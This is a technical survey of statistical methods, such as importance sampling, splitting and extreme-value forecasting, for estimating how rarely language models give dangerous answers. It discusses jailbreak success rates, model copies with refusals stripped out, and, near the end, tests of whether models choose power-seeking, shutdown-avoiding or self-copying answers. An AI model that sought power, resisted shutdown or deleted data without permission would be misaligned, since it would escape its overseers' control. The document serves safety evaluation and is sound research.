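The main danger is a proposal that fails often but in the wrong way. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to some request once in 10,000 attempts. Nine times out of ten it presents the answer as fiction, and otherwise it simply complies. The evaluator steers a copy that simply complies half the time but hardly ever writes fiction:

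| Kind of failure | Rate in the real model | Rate in the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.00002 |
| Fiction | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 |

A sample of 1,000 answers from this proposal contains about 500 plain failures and has a 99% chance of containing no fiction. If it contains none, the estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the true rate. Since all the weights are equal, the usual formula gives a narrow 95% interval, from 0.94 to 1.06 in 100,000.

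The other 1% of the time, the sample includes a piece of fiction, which adds 9 / 1,000 to the estimate and makes it about 90 times too high. The method is unbiased because, over many repetitions, these rare large overestimates balance the common underestimates. But an evaluator who runs it once will almost certainly report a tenth of the true rate.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had a model write code that encrypts data and counted how often the code was insecure. Direct sampling found 21 failures in 175,104 answers. Importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, and even the upper end of its 95% interval was 50 times too low. None of the 21 insecure programs had appeared among the failures sampled from the proposal distribution.

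In another of their experiments, a single answer accounted for 99% of one estimate. When the researchers altered the proposal further to make failures more common, the new sample did not include that answer, and the estimate was too low by a factor of 283.

### Checking an estimate

The usual check is the *effective sample size*, which measures how evenly the weights are spread over the failures:

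(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Fifty failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 50. If the evaluator adds one failure with 100 times the weight of the others, the effective sample size of the 51 failures drops to 2.2. It also helps to check the largest weight's share of the estimate, which here is two-thirds. When so much depends on one answer, the evaluator needs more samples or a better proposal.

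But both checks use only the failures in the sample. In the fiction example, the effective sample size is 500 out of 500, the maximum, and no single failure supplies more than 0.2% of the estimate. Yang and colleagues warn that a high effective sample size gives no information about kinds of failure missing from the sample.

To find those, the evaluator needs information from elsewhere. If red-teamers or users have found a real failure, the evaluator can calculate its weight without drawing any samples. A single piece of dangerous fiction would reveal the problem in the example, because its weight would be about 450,000 times that of a plain answer.

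The evaluator can also build several proposals in different ways and compare their estimates. A copy steered towards fiction would give an estimate of about 9 in 100,000, and the disagreement with the first estimate would show that at least one proposal was missing some failures. Drawing half the sample from each copy, and calculating the weights from the average of their two probabilities, would give the correct total of 10 in 100,000. Agreement between the two estimates would offer some reassurance, but both proposals could be missing the same third kind of failure.

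Even if the estimate passes all of these checks, it is not an upper bound on the failure rate. If the evaluator also sampled 3,000 answers from the real model and found no failures, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, and a careful report would give that figure next to the much lower estimate.

### Training the proposal

Steering requires examples of the failure, which are hard to collect when the failure is very rare. *Iterative unalignment*, which Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, trains a proposal distribution without such examples.

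The evaluator first chooses a *surrogate*, a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. If the failure is an agent that deletes important data without permission, the surrogate could be based on the probability that it issues a delete command at all. In each round of training, the proposal writes a batch of text, and the training adjusts its weights (the model's internal parameters, unrelated to importance weights) to increase

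surrogate score − λ × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the effective sample size falls below a target, λ increases, which keeps the proposal closer to the original. After 300 rounds, the evaluator stops training and draws a fresh sample for the estimate.

It's better for the surrogate to be too broad than too narrow. If it also rewards deletions that the user authorised, the proposal will produce some harmless answers, which only waste samples. If it doesn't reward one way of deleting data, training may make that kind of failure even rarer in the proposal, and the penalty can't reverse that. The method discourages the proposal from concentrating on a few kinds of failure, but the evaluator still has to think of a surrogate that covers them all.

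The researchers tested the method on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. They chose simple events, mostly whether a particular word appears in a short text, so that they could calculate the true rates from the models' next-token probabilities. These calculations were accurate to within about 1%, even for the rarest words.

Importance sampling can estimate how often GPT-2 Small produces rare words in 50-token texts. For words with a rate between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate, while direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even with training included, importance sampling was on average more than 800 times more efficient. But a factor of ten is a much looser standard than a 10% error.

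The method saved less computation on more complicated events. When the event was three words appearing in any order, which happened about 4 times in a million, the method needed one-eleventh as much computation as direct sampling, including training. For a similar event that happened 2 times in 10,000, training raised the total to over four times that of direct sampling. The method is therefore most useful for extremely rare failures.

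These tests also gave the method nearly ideal surrogates, because training can make a word appear more often by raising its probability at every step. Nobody has an equally good score for how close an agent is to sabotaging a project, or a known true rate to compare the estimate with.

### Following a trend back to the real model

Reichherzer and colleagues try to avoid the problem by relying less on importance weights. Their method, published in October 2026, requires two versions of a model, from before and after training that was meant to remove a failure. It has the three steps in its name:

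1. **Amplify.** The evaluator compares the two versions' token probabilities to see how training changed the model, then pushes the model in the opposite direction. A setting called α (alpha) controls how far. It is −1 for the later version, 0 for the earlier one, and above 0 for altered models that fail more often than either.
2. **Locate.** The evaluator looks for a value of α at which failures are common but their rate is still rising steadily. This takes no judging, because the evaluator uses the divergence between the altered model and the earlier version as a rough guide to the failure rate.
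3. **Estimate.** The evaluator draws about 1,000 answers at that α, has a judge count the failures, and extends the trend in a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the real models.

The slope of the line comes from the failing answers themselves. For each one, the evaluator calculates how fast the logarithm of its probability changes with α, and the average of these is the slope:

log(rate at the target) ≈ log(rate at α) − (α − target) × slope

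In the paper's main example, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed at an α of 4.5. Suppose the slope meant that the failure rate fell by a factor of five with each step back. The later version is 5.5 steps away, so its estimated failure rate would be 12% / 5^5.5, or about 1.7 in 100,000.

The researchers tested the method on one small model, Qwen3-8B, with 29 failure rates for short code expressions and 12 for longer functions. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. This table shows five of the results for functions, with importance sampling applied to the same altered answers. An estimate of 1 would match direct sampling exactly:

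| Task | Failures in direct sampling | Share of these also found among the altered models' failures | Importance sampling | Amplify, Locate, Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data, later version | 21 of 175,104 | 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| Reading a file, after 8 training steps | 5 of 50,000 | 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| Reading a file, after 9 training steps | 8 of 100,000 | 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| Encrypting data, earlier version | 20 of 5,120 | 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
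| Generating a key, earlier version | 37 of 5,120 | 100% | 0.94 | 1.21 |

Importance sampling was usually more accurate than the straight line when the altered models reproduced nearly all the real failures. When they reproduced few or none, importance sampling estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more, and the straight line was more accurate.

The straight line can also miss a kind of failure. In the file-reading task, the training was meant to stop the model from using an unsafe function. All eight failures that remained after nine training steps came from a different mistake, in which the code read the file safely but did not handle an error. The estimate from the line was about eight times too low, and the one from importance sampling was 24 times too low.

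The method outputs both estimates so that the evaluator can compare them. For the later version of the encryption model, they differed by a factor of 100, which was a clear warning. For the file-reading model, they differed by only a factor of three, even though both were far too low.

Importance sampling with a proposal chosen by cross-entropy was the most accurate method for the short expressions, where each failure took a single form. Its typical error was a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for the straight line, but it required about four times as many judged answers. This comparison used only the selection step from Angell and colleagues' method, without steering, mixing or switching, so it doesn't show how well the full method would have performed.

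The evaluator should not make an estimate if more than half of the altered answers fail, because the trend flattens as the rate approaches 100%. The researchers excluded one task for this reason. The straight-line estimate for that task would have been 11 times too high for one version of the model and 71 times too high for the other. They added this rule after collecting the direct counts for the task, so the results don't show how well it would catch new cases.

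### Chance over answers and chance over prompts

All the methods above hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model fails on it. But if a chatbot fails 1 time in 10,000 across all its traffic, each prompt might have a 1-in-10,000 chance of a bad answer, or one prompt in 10,000 might get a bad answer every time. In the second case, an evaluator could sample answers to an ordinary prompt forever without seeing a failure, so finding these failures requires a search over prompts.

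Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, were the first to study this problem for language models. They had the model always choose its most likely next token, so only the prompt was random. Each prompt was a string of random tokens, such as English words or fragments of computer code, and a "failure" occurred when the model's next token was a particular one.

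The experiments used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and focused on tokens that a model would output on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 prompts. The researchers measured these rates with about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each estimation method could then run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for direct sampling to reliably find even one case.

Two of their methods apply importance sampling to prompts. The first estimates how much each possible token at each position pushes the model towards the target, then draws the helpful tokens more often. It treats positions separately, so it can miss prompts that work only because of a combination of tokens. The second changes a prompt one token at a time and tends to keep changes that help, which lets it find such combinations. The first method did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger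 ones.

Red-teamers also search for prompts that cause failures. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling if the evaluator can calculate the weights, which requires knowing how likely each prompt was in ordinary use and how likely the red team was to try it. Without those probabilities, the evaluator can't convert a red team's success rate into a failure rate for ordinary users.

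Their other approach, *activation extrapolation*, estimates the failure rate without searching for a failing prompt. The evaluator records the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,000 records into about 4 billion artificial ones, and the evaluator calculates what share of these would produce the target token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

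Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were more accurate than direct sampling. But many of the raw estimates were zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. An evaluator testing a real system wouldn't know the true rates, so they couldn't make this adjustment.

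*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returned to the same test with a scoring rule that can handle estimates of zero. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable prompt and estimated zero. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for these tokens. A new method, which approaches the failure in stages, had less bias and usually scored best when the rule penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When the rule penalized underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation scored best because its errors tended to be overestimates.

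Extrapolation might also work where any search would fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero. But the outputs behave like random numbers, so a researcher can still calculate the probability of each one.

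These experiments are far from a real safety test. Real prompts aren't strings of independent random tokens, and a developer could easily block a single dangerous token. A chatbot's failures also depend on both which prompt it receives and which answer it happens to generate. In principle, an evaluator could draw prompts from one proposal and answers from another, then multiply the two weights. None of these studies tried that, and it would require a realistic model of what users type, including how likely each prompt is.

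## Measuring rare failures in stages, and without access to the model's weights

In *splitting*, the evaluator breaks a rare failure into a chain of fairly likely steps and measures them one at a time. Unlike importance sampling, this doesn't require a proposal that fails often and in the same ways as the real model. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. Engineers have long used a version called *subset simulation* to estimate how likely structures are to fail.

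### One in a million, in six stages

Suppose the evaluator can score how close each run of a model comes to failing. Subset simulation then works like this:

1. Run the model 1,000 times and score every run.
2. Keep the 100 runs with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold for this stage, which about one run in ten passes.
3. Copy the 100 survivors and vary the copies to produce 900 new runs that also pass the threshold.
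4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the runs are failures, then count them.

The failure rate is the product of the stages:

P(failure) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2, having passed 1) × … × P(fail, having passed the last threshold)

If 1 run in 10 passes each stage, six stages can measure a probability of one in a million with 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. If the runs within each stage were independent, the relative error would be √(6 × 0.9 / 100), or about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to get the same error. In practice the error of the staged method is larger, because many copies descend from the same few survivors.

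Evaluators commonly vary a copy in one of two ways. If the model's answers are random, the evaluator can keep the beginning of an answer and have the model write a new ending. If the prompts are random, the evaluator can make small changes to a prompt and reject any change that drops the run below the threshold.

### How a poor score ruins the estimate

Some failures have a natural score for how close a run came to them. If the failure is an answer of 20,000 tokens, an answer of 10,000 is closer to it than an answer of 500. But an agent either deletes important data or it doesn't, and an ordinary run may not show how close the agent came to doing so.

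Yang and colleagues explain why a good score is hard to build for such failures. The ideal score would be the probability that a run will end in failure, given the text so far. Before the model has written anything, that probability is the failure rate, so calculating the ideal score would require already knowing the rate the evaluator is trying to measure. Training a model to predict failure doesn't solve this, because the training requires examples of the failure.

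If the score doesn't predict failure, the runs the evaluator keeps are no closer to failing than the discarded ones. A score that predicts only some failures is more dangerous. Suppose nine in ten harmful answers start like refusals and score low until the last sentence. The evaluator will discard most of them in the first stage and usually report about a tenth of the true rate.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated how often small changes to an image make a model misread a handwritten digit. The true average was 0.40%, but standard subset simulation gave 0.96% because a loose threshold made it count near misses as failures.

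They then estimated how often jailbreaks succeed, scoring each answer by the internal activations of a safety classifier, Llama Guard. Their best score gave an average error of 2.6%, while the score they had used for the digits gave 56.6%. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, but the overall rates were low because the researchers assumed that few users are attackers. The method also needs a correction factor calculated from labelled jailbreaks. When they reused the factor from one type of attack on another, the error was about 42%. Recalculating the factor reduced it to 2.9%.

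Wang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate is more than 20 times the true rate. This limits overestimates, but underestimates are the greater concern for a safety evaluator.

### Moving effort between partial answers

In October 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues) adapted a method from molecular simulation. The adapted method uses only the original model. It gives every partial answer a weight, so it can take more samples from those that seem likely to lead to the rare event without distorting the estimate.

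Suppose the model starts 100 stories, each with a weight of 1%. After a few words, the evaluator sorts them into 96 harmless openings and 4 hostile ones, then copies some openings and drops others so that each group has 50. The 50 harmless openings share 96% of the weight, or 1.92% each, and the 50 hostile openings share 4%, or 0.08% each. The model continues all 100 stories, and the evaluator regroups them at regular intervals. If ten stories with a weight of 0.08% each turn out toxic, the estimated rate of toxic stories is 0.8%.

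The estimate is unbiased for any way of grouping the openings, so a poor score doesn't shift the average over many repetitions. But it can make a single estimate almost useless. The researchers tested this with a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. In the table, an efficiency of 2 means that each sample is worth two direct ones. The figures for direct sampling and the two rival methods' efficiencies follow from the paper's numbers:

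| Method | Estimates of exactly zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouping by activations, then by toxicity | 2.9% | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouping by toxicity only | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 91% | 0.18 |
| Importance sampling with a steered model | 10.9% | 0.62 |
| Twisted SMC, which learns to guide the model | 12.5% | 0.47 |

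The best version almost always found some toxic stories, but it was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Toxicity alone was a poor guide because the first few words of a story seldom show whether it will become toxic. The paper compares the methods' average estimates with a reference rate, but that rate is based on only about 13 toxic stories, so differences of a few per cent mean little.

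The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 answers per estimate and five repetitions. The estimates varied about as much as those from direct sampling would for a disinformation request that succeeded 2.6% of the time, but less than half as much for a request about illegal goods that succeeded 0.25% of the time. This fits the general rule that splitting helps more as failures get rarer, though five repetitions are too few to measure the gain well.

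Samples from Weighted Ensemble remain useful if the evaluator later changes the definition of failure. In another story test, Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of toxicity after sampling, which raised the true rate from 4 to 29 in 100,000. Three of the four versions of Weighted Ensemble gave estimates of 28 to 30 in 100,000 from the old samples, while the two rival methods gave 11 and 12.

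### Rewriting one answer thousands of times

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each answer is a variation on the one before. The evaluator cuts an answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new version has a higher score, it replaces the old one. If it has a lower score, it replaces the old one with probability

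e^(−*b* × drop in score)

where *b* sets how hard the method pushes towards failure. The researchers raised *b* in ten steps. They then combined the samples from all ten with ordinary ones, using a formula from computational chemistry that corrects for the push.

They asked how often TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. The chain generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million direct samples and reached stories far rarer than any in the direct sample. Many were repetitive, and in one the syllable "ru" repeats dozens of times. Doubling the chain's length changed some of the lowest estimates by nearly their full value, so they are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

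The method suits reading difficulty, which rises gradually. Dorman and colleagues say the evaluator needs a smoother substitute for the score when a failure is usually absent. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known rates, it found no cases of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Each rewrite builds on the last answer, so the chain has trouble reaching failures that look nothing like its current text.

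### Splitting on activations instead of prompts

Parulekar and Liu used *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which also sets its thresholds from the data. They applied it to a model's internal activations because these are numbers and can be changed slightly, whereas changing a single word may alter a prompt completely. They used Wu and Hilton's test, in which the model fails if it produces a particular next token after a random prompt.

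The method fits a probability distribution to the activations from ordinary prompts, then draws artificial activations from it. It scores each one by how far the target token is ahead of the most likely other token, so the score is negative until the failure occurs. At each stage, the method drops the activations that score below a cutoff, copies the rest and slightly changes the copies, rejecting any change that takes a copy's score below the cutoff.

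This score is unusually good because it measures exactly how far the model is from the failure. The weak point is the fitted distribution. Some artificial activations may not correspond to any possible prompt, and the distribution's poor fit in the tails led to some severe underestimates, most visibly for prompts made of hexadecimal characters. The test also covers only single tokens and tiny models.

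### The claim of 30 times fewer runs

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate how often Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests. They use a second copy of the model from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse. At every token, they blend the two models' *logits*, the raw scores that determine the token probabilities. The method then has three steps:

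1. Start with a blend that is 95% original and reduce that share by 5 points at a time, with ten answers at each blend, until at least half the answers comply.
2. Move back towards the original, with up to 100 answers at each blend, until none comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to the original model.

Suppose the model complies 30% of the time when the blend is 70% original and 3% of the time when it is 80% original. Each 10 points cuts the rate to a tenth, so the estimate for the original model is 0.03%.

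The "30 times" figure refers to ranking prompts. The researchers took requests that Qwen refused 100 times out of 100 and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method distinguished the two groups as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. This helps decide which prompts to investigate, but a method can rank prompts well and still get every rate wrong by a factor of ten.

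The method also assumes that the straight line continues into a range where the evaluator has no data. The researchers call this an empirical pattern that may break in other settings. They report that the method beat importance sampling, but the version they compared it with used the refusal-free model as the proposal distribution, without the tuning that makes importance sampling efficient.

### When the auditor sees only the answers

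An outside auditor usually can't see a model's logits or activations. Weighted Ensemble and the Markov chain can work without them, but only if the auditor can make the model continue a partial answer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and complete answers. It applies subset simulation to the prompts.

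To make prompts easy to vary, RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt using the token embeddings of a small open model, the *surrogate*. Changing the numbers slightly produces a related prompt, and the auditor can do this without knowing anything about the model under test.

The researchers tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured how often a model writes at least 20,000 tokens and, for the open models, how often it repeats itself almost endlessly. Both behaviours waste computing power and have natural scores.

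For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the top tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 878 tokens. The next thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about 335 of the last 1,000 answers reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.034%

This took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of direct samples would contain about one such answer. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of the GPT-5.4 answers that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used the whole allowance, so the user would have seen no text. Claude's rate is lower partly because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Among the prompts that got through, the rate would be about 0.12%.

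With the same surrogate, the open models' rates ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. But the estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself on 5.0% of the prompts from one surrogate and 0.09% of those from another. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts, but Eshra and colleagues state that they are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The researchers checked four of their results against direct sampling and found good agreement, but they don't claim accuracy for much rarer events.

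RareTrap would be harder to apply to dangerous answers. If more than 90% of the first answers are flat refusals with the same score, the top tenth includes refusals, and the scores don't show which of them came closest to complying. The auditor could instead score answers using the activations of their own safety classifier, as Wang and colleagues did, because that requires only the text of the answer.

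### How to compare estimates of tiny rates

An evaluator can choose between these methods by testing them on failures with known rates and scoring the errors. Squared error, the usual score, works badly because tiny rates have tiny errors. If the true rate is 1 in 100 million, an estimate of zero scores better than one that is ten times too high, although zero wrongly suggests that the failure never happens. Averaging over many failures makes this worse, because a 10% error on a rate of 1 in 100,000 counts 10,000 times as much as estimating zero for the 1-in-100-million failure.

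Comparing logarithms fixes the problem of scale, but the logarithm of zero is undefined. Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule avoids this problem. For a true rate *r* and an estimate *s*, the penalty is

*r*^(α − 2) × ∫ (*t* − *r*) / (*t* + ε)^α d*t*, from *t* = *r* to *t* = *s*

The integral adds up the distance from the true rate over every value *t* between the true rate and the estimate. Dividing by (*t* + ε)^α gives more weight to values near zero, so a larger α (alpha) makes the penalty for underestimates heavier. The small constant ε (epsilon) keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same for rare and common failures.

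For a true rate of 1 in 100 million, with the paper's values of ε, the penalties are:

| Estimate | Squared error | New rule, α = 1.5 | New rule, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 81 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 | 6.7 |
| Zero | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 103 | 30,000 |

An evaluator who worries more about missing a catastrophe than raising a false alarm should use an α above 1.5, and should choose it before seeing which method scores best. The penalty for an estimate of zero depends on ε, which the evaluator also chooses, although Parulekar and Liu found that their rankings stayed the same when they varied ε by a factor of 10,000. The "known" rates are also uncertain. For a rate of one in a billion, their reference value would be based on about four cases in 4.3 billion prompts, giving it a standard error of 48%.

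An average penalty can also hide how much a method's accuracy varies from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues instead report the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of repeated runs stay within. This measure suits an evaluator who can run the method only once. An estimate of zero is infinitely far from the truth on this scale, so a method that returns zero more than 5% of the time fails. Of the methods in the toxic-story table, only the best version of Weighted Ensemble would pass.

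This table compares the methods in this section:

| Method | Access needed | Failure rates tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation with a learned score (Wang and colleagues) | Answers and labelled failures | For jailbreaks, about 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000 | Needs new labels for each type of attack |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial answers; activations for the best version | About 1 in 26 to 1 in 80,000 | Can do worse than direct sampling if the score is poor |
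| Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial answers | Direct samples could check it to about 1 in a million | Can miss failures unlike its current answer |
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Full access to the model | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | Artificial activations may match no real prompt |
| Blending two models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Logits of the model and of a less safe version | Mostly below 1 in 100, checked to 1 in 100,000 | Assumes a straight line; the main test covers only ranking |
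| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Answers only | Every prompt to about 1 in 4,000 | Gives rates for artificial prompts, not real use |

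## Forecasting failures at the scale of real use

Developers test a chatbot on thousands of prompts, but its users may send billions. If one answer in ten million is dangerous, the test will almost certainly miss the problem. At a billion answers a day, the chatbot would still give about 100 dangerous ones daily.

Importance sampling can measure a tiny failure rate on a prompt that the evaluator already has, but it doesn't show how high the rate will be on the worst of a billion future prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast this from a small test. The method uses the probability of failure on each prompt, which is informative even if every answer in the test was harmless. A prompt that leads to a failure once in 10,000 attempts is more worrying than one that does so once in a billion, although 100 test answers would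 probably reveal no failures on either.

### A line through the ten worst prompts

The forecast has five steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability *p* of each test prompt.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p* and has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line through the scores can never give a probability above 100%.
3. Take the ten highest scores and use their ranks to estimate how rare they are. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, two in 1,000 as high as the second, and so on.
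4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares and the scores.
5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

If *S* is the share of prompts with a score above ψ (psi), the fitted line is

log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* is negative. Let *Q* be the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. At that score *S* is 1/*n*, so −log *n* = *aQ* + *b*, and

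*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

The paper prints this last formula with −*b* instead of +*b*, which matters to anyone who copies it into software.

A simple example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails with a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 with a probability of one in 10,000. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so ten times as many prompts add about 0.41 to the highest score. A further hundredfold increase adds 0.81, which gives −1.41 for the worst prompt in 100,000. That score corresponds to a failure probability of e^(−e^1.41), or about 1.7%. The line through the two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.52. With the wrong sign, the formula would give 99.6%.

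The forecast is very sensitive to the test results. The last column of this table shows what happens if the worst prompt in 1,000 is ten times less likely to fail:

| Prompts in real use | Forecast if the worst in 1,000 fails 1 time in 10,000 | Forecast if it fails 1 time in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.22% | 0.007% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 0.13% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 2.1% |

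At 100,000 prompts, the tenfold difference in the test has become a fiftyfold difference in the forecast.

### Why the scores might follow a line

A straight line means that each equal step up in score removes the same fraction of the remaining prompts. In the example, one prompt in 1,000 scores above −2.22, one in 10,000 above −1.81 and one in 100,000 above −1.41.

*Extreme value theory*, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives the reason to expect this. Just as averages of many independent measurements tend towards a bell curve, the highest of many independent measurements tends, under broad conditions, towards one of three families of curves. In the Gumbel family, the tail is close to the straight line that the forecast relies on.

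The theory doesn't show that prompts belong to the Gumbel family, so Jones and colleagues rely on an analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Trying more prompts is also a kind of search, so the worst prompt might get worse in a similarly regular way. Even within the Gumbel family, a tail may straighten slowly. The bell curve's tail, for example, keeps bending.

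### Three measures of risk in real use

The same line gives three different forecasts:

| Measure | Meaning | Forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | The highest failure probability among *n* prompts | 1.7% for 100,000 prompts |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of prompts with a failure probability above a chosen threshold | One prompt in 2.6 million, for a threshold of 10% |
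| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure if each of *n* prompts gets one answer | About 12% for 100,000 prompts |

Worst-prompt risk suits a developer who worries about an attacker finding one very effective prompt and using it repeatedly. Behaviour frequency shows how common such prompts are. Aggregate risk is the most relevant measure when a single failure would be a catastrophe. For prompts with failure probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

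1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

In the example, the aggregate risk is much higher than the worst-prompt risk because many small probabilities add up. About nine-tenths of the aggregate risk comes from prompts worse than any of the 1,000, so it depends almost entirely on the extended part of the line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemistry and biology. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The researchers then forecast the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For worst-prompt risk, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others.

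They compared the line with a simpler *log-normal* method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts. Ordinary prompts therefore dominate the fit, although the forecast concerns extreme ones. The average errors, converted from logarithms into factors, were:

| Forecast | Line through the ten worst | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 50 times too high or too low | 240 times |
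| Behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk | 20 times | 330 times |

The line's worst-prompt forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

The average error of a factor of 50 overstates how far off most of the worst-prompt forecasts were, since 72% were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of those misses may not have mattered, since a forecast of 10⁻²⁰ and a true value of 10⁻²⁵ would lead to the same decision. In absolute terms, the average error was below two percentage points.

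Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a higher figure, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten. That figure is for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, and forecasts from larger tests tended to be more accurate. The summary also describes forecasts for millions of prompts, but the experiments extended tests by at most about a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would extend them a millionfold.

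Most of these tests also defined failure narrowly. To save computing, the researchers measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, or a key word within it, although a model can reveal the same information in many other sentences. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. The worst-prompt forecasts in this test were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, but they extended to at most 10,000 prompts.

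That result may be too favourable, because estimates from so few answers are noisy. If every prompt truly failed 1% of the time and the evaluator sampled 100 answers to each, the highest estimated failure rate would be about 5% among 1,000 prompts and 6% or 7% among 10,000. The worst prompt would seem to get worse with scale even though every prompt was equally likely to fail. Comparing the forecast with equally noisy estimates for the larger set would not reveal the problem. An evaluator can avoid it by collecting fresh answers to the ten worst prompts before fitting the line.

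### Power-seeking answers and red-teaming

Even a harmless instruction might bring out bad behaviour in a model, though dangerous requests usually come from people trying to misuse it. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 *system prompts* (the instructions that developers give a model before users see it) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of 107 questions, each with two possible answers, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

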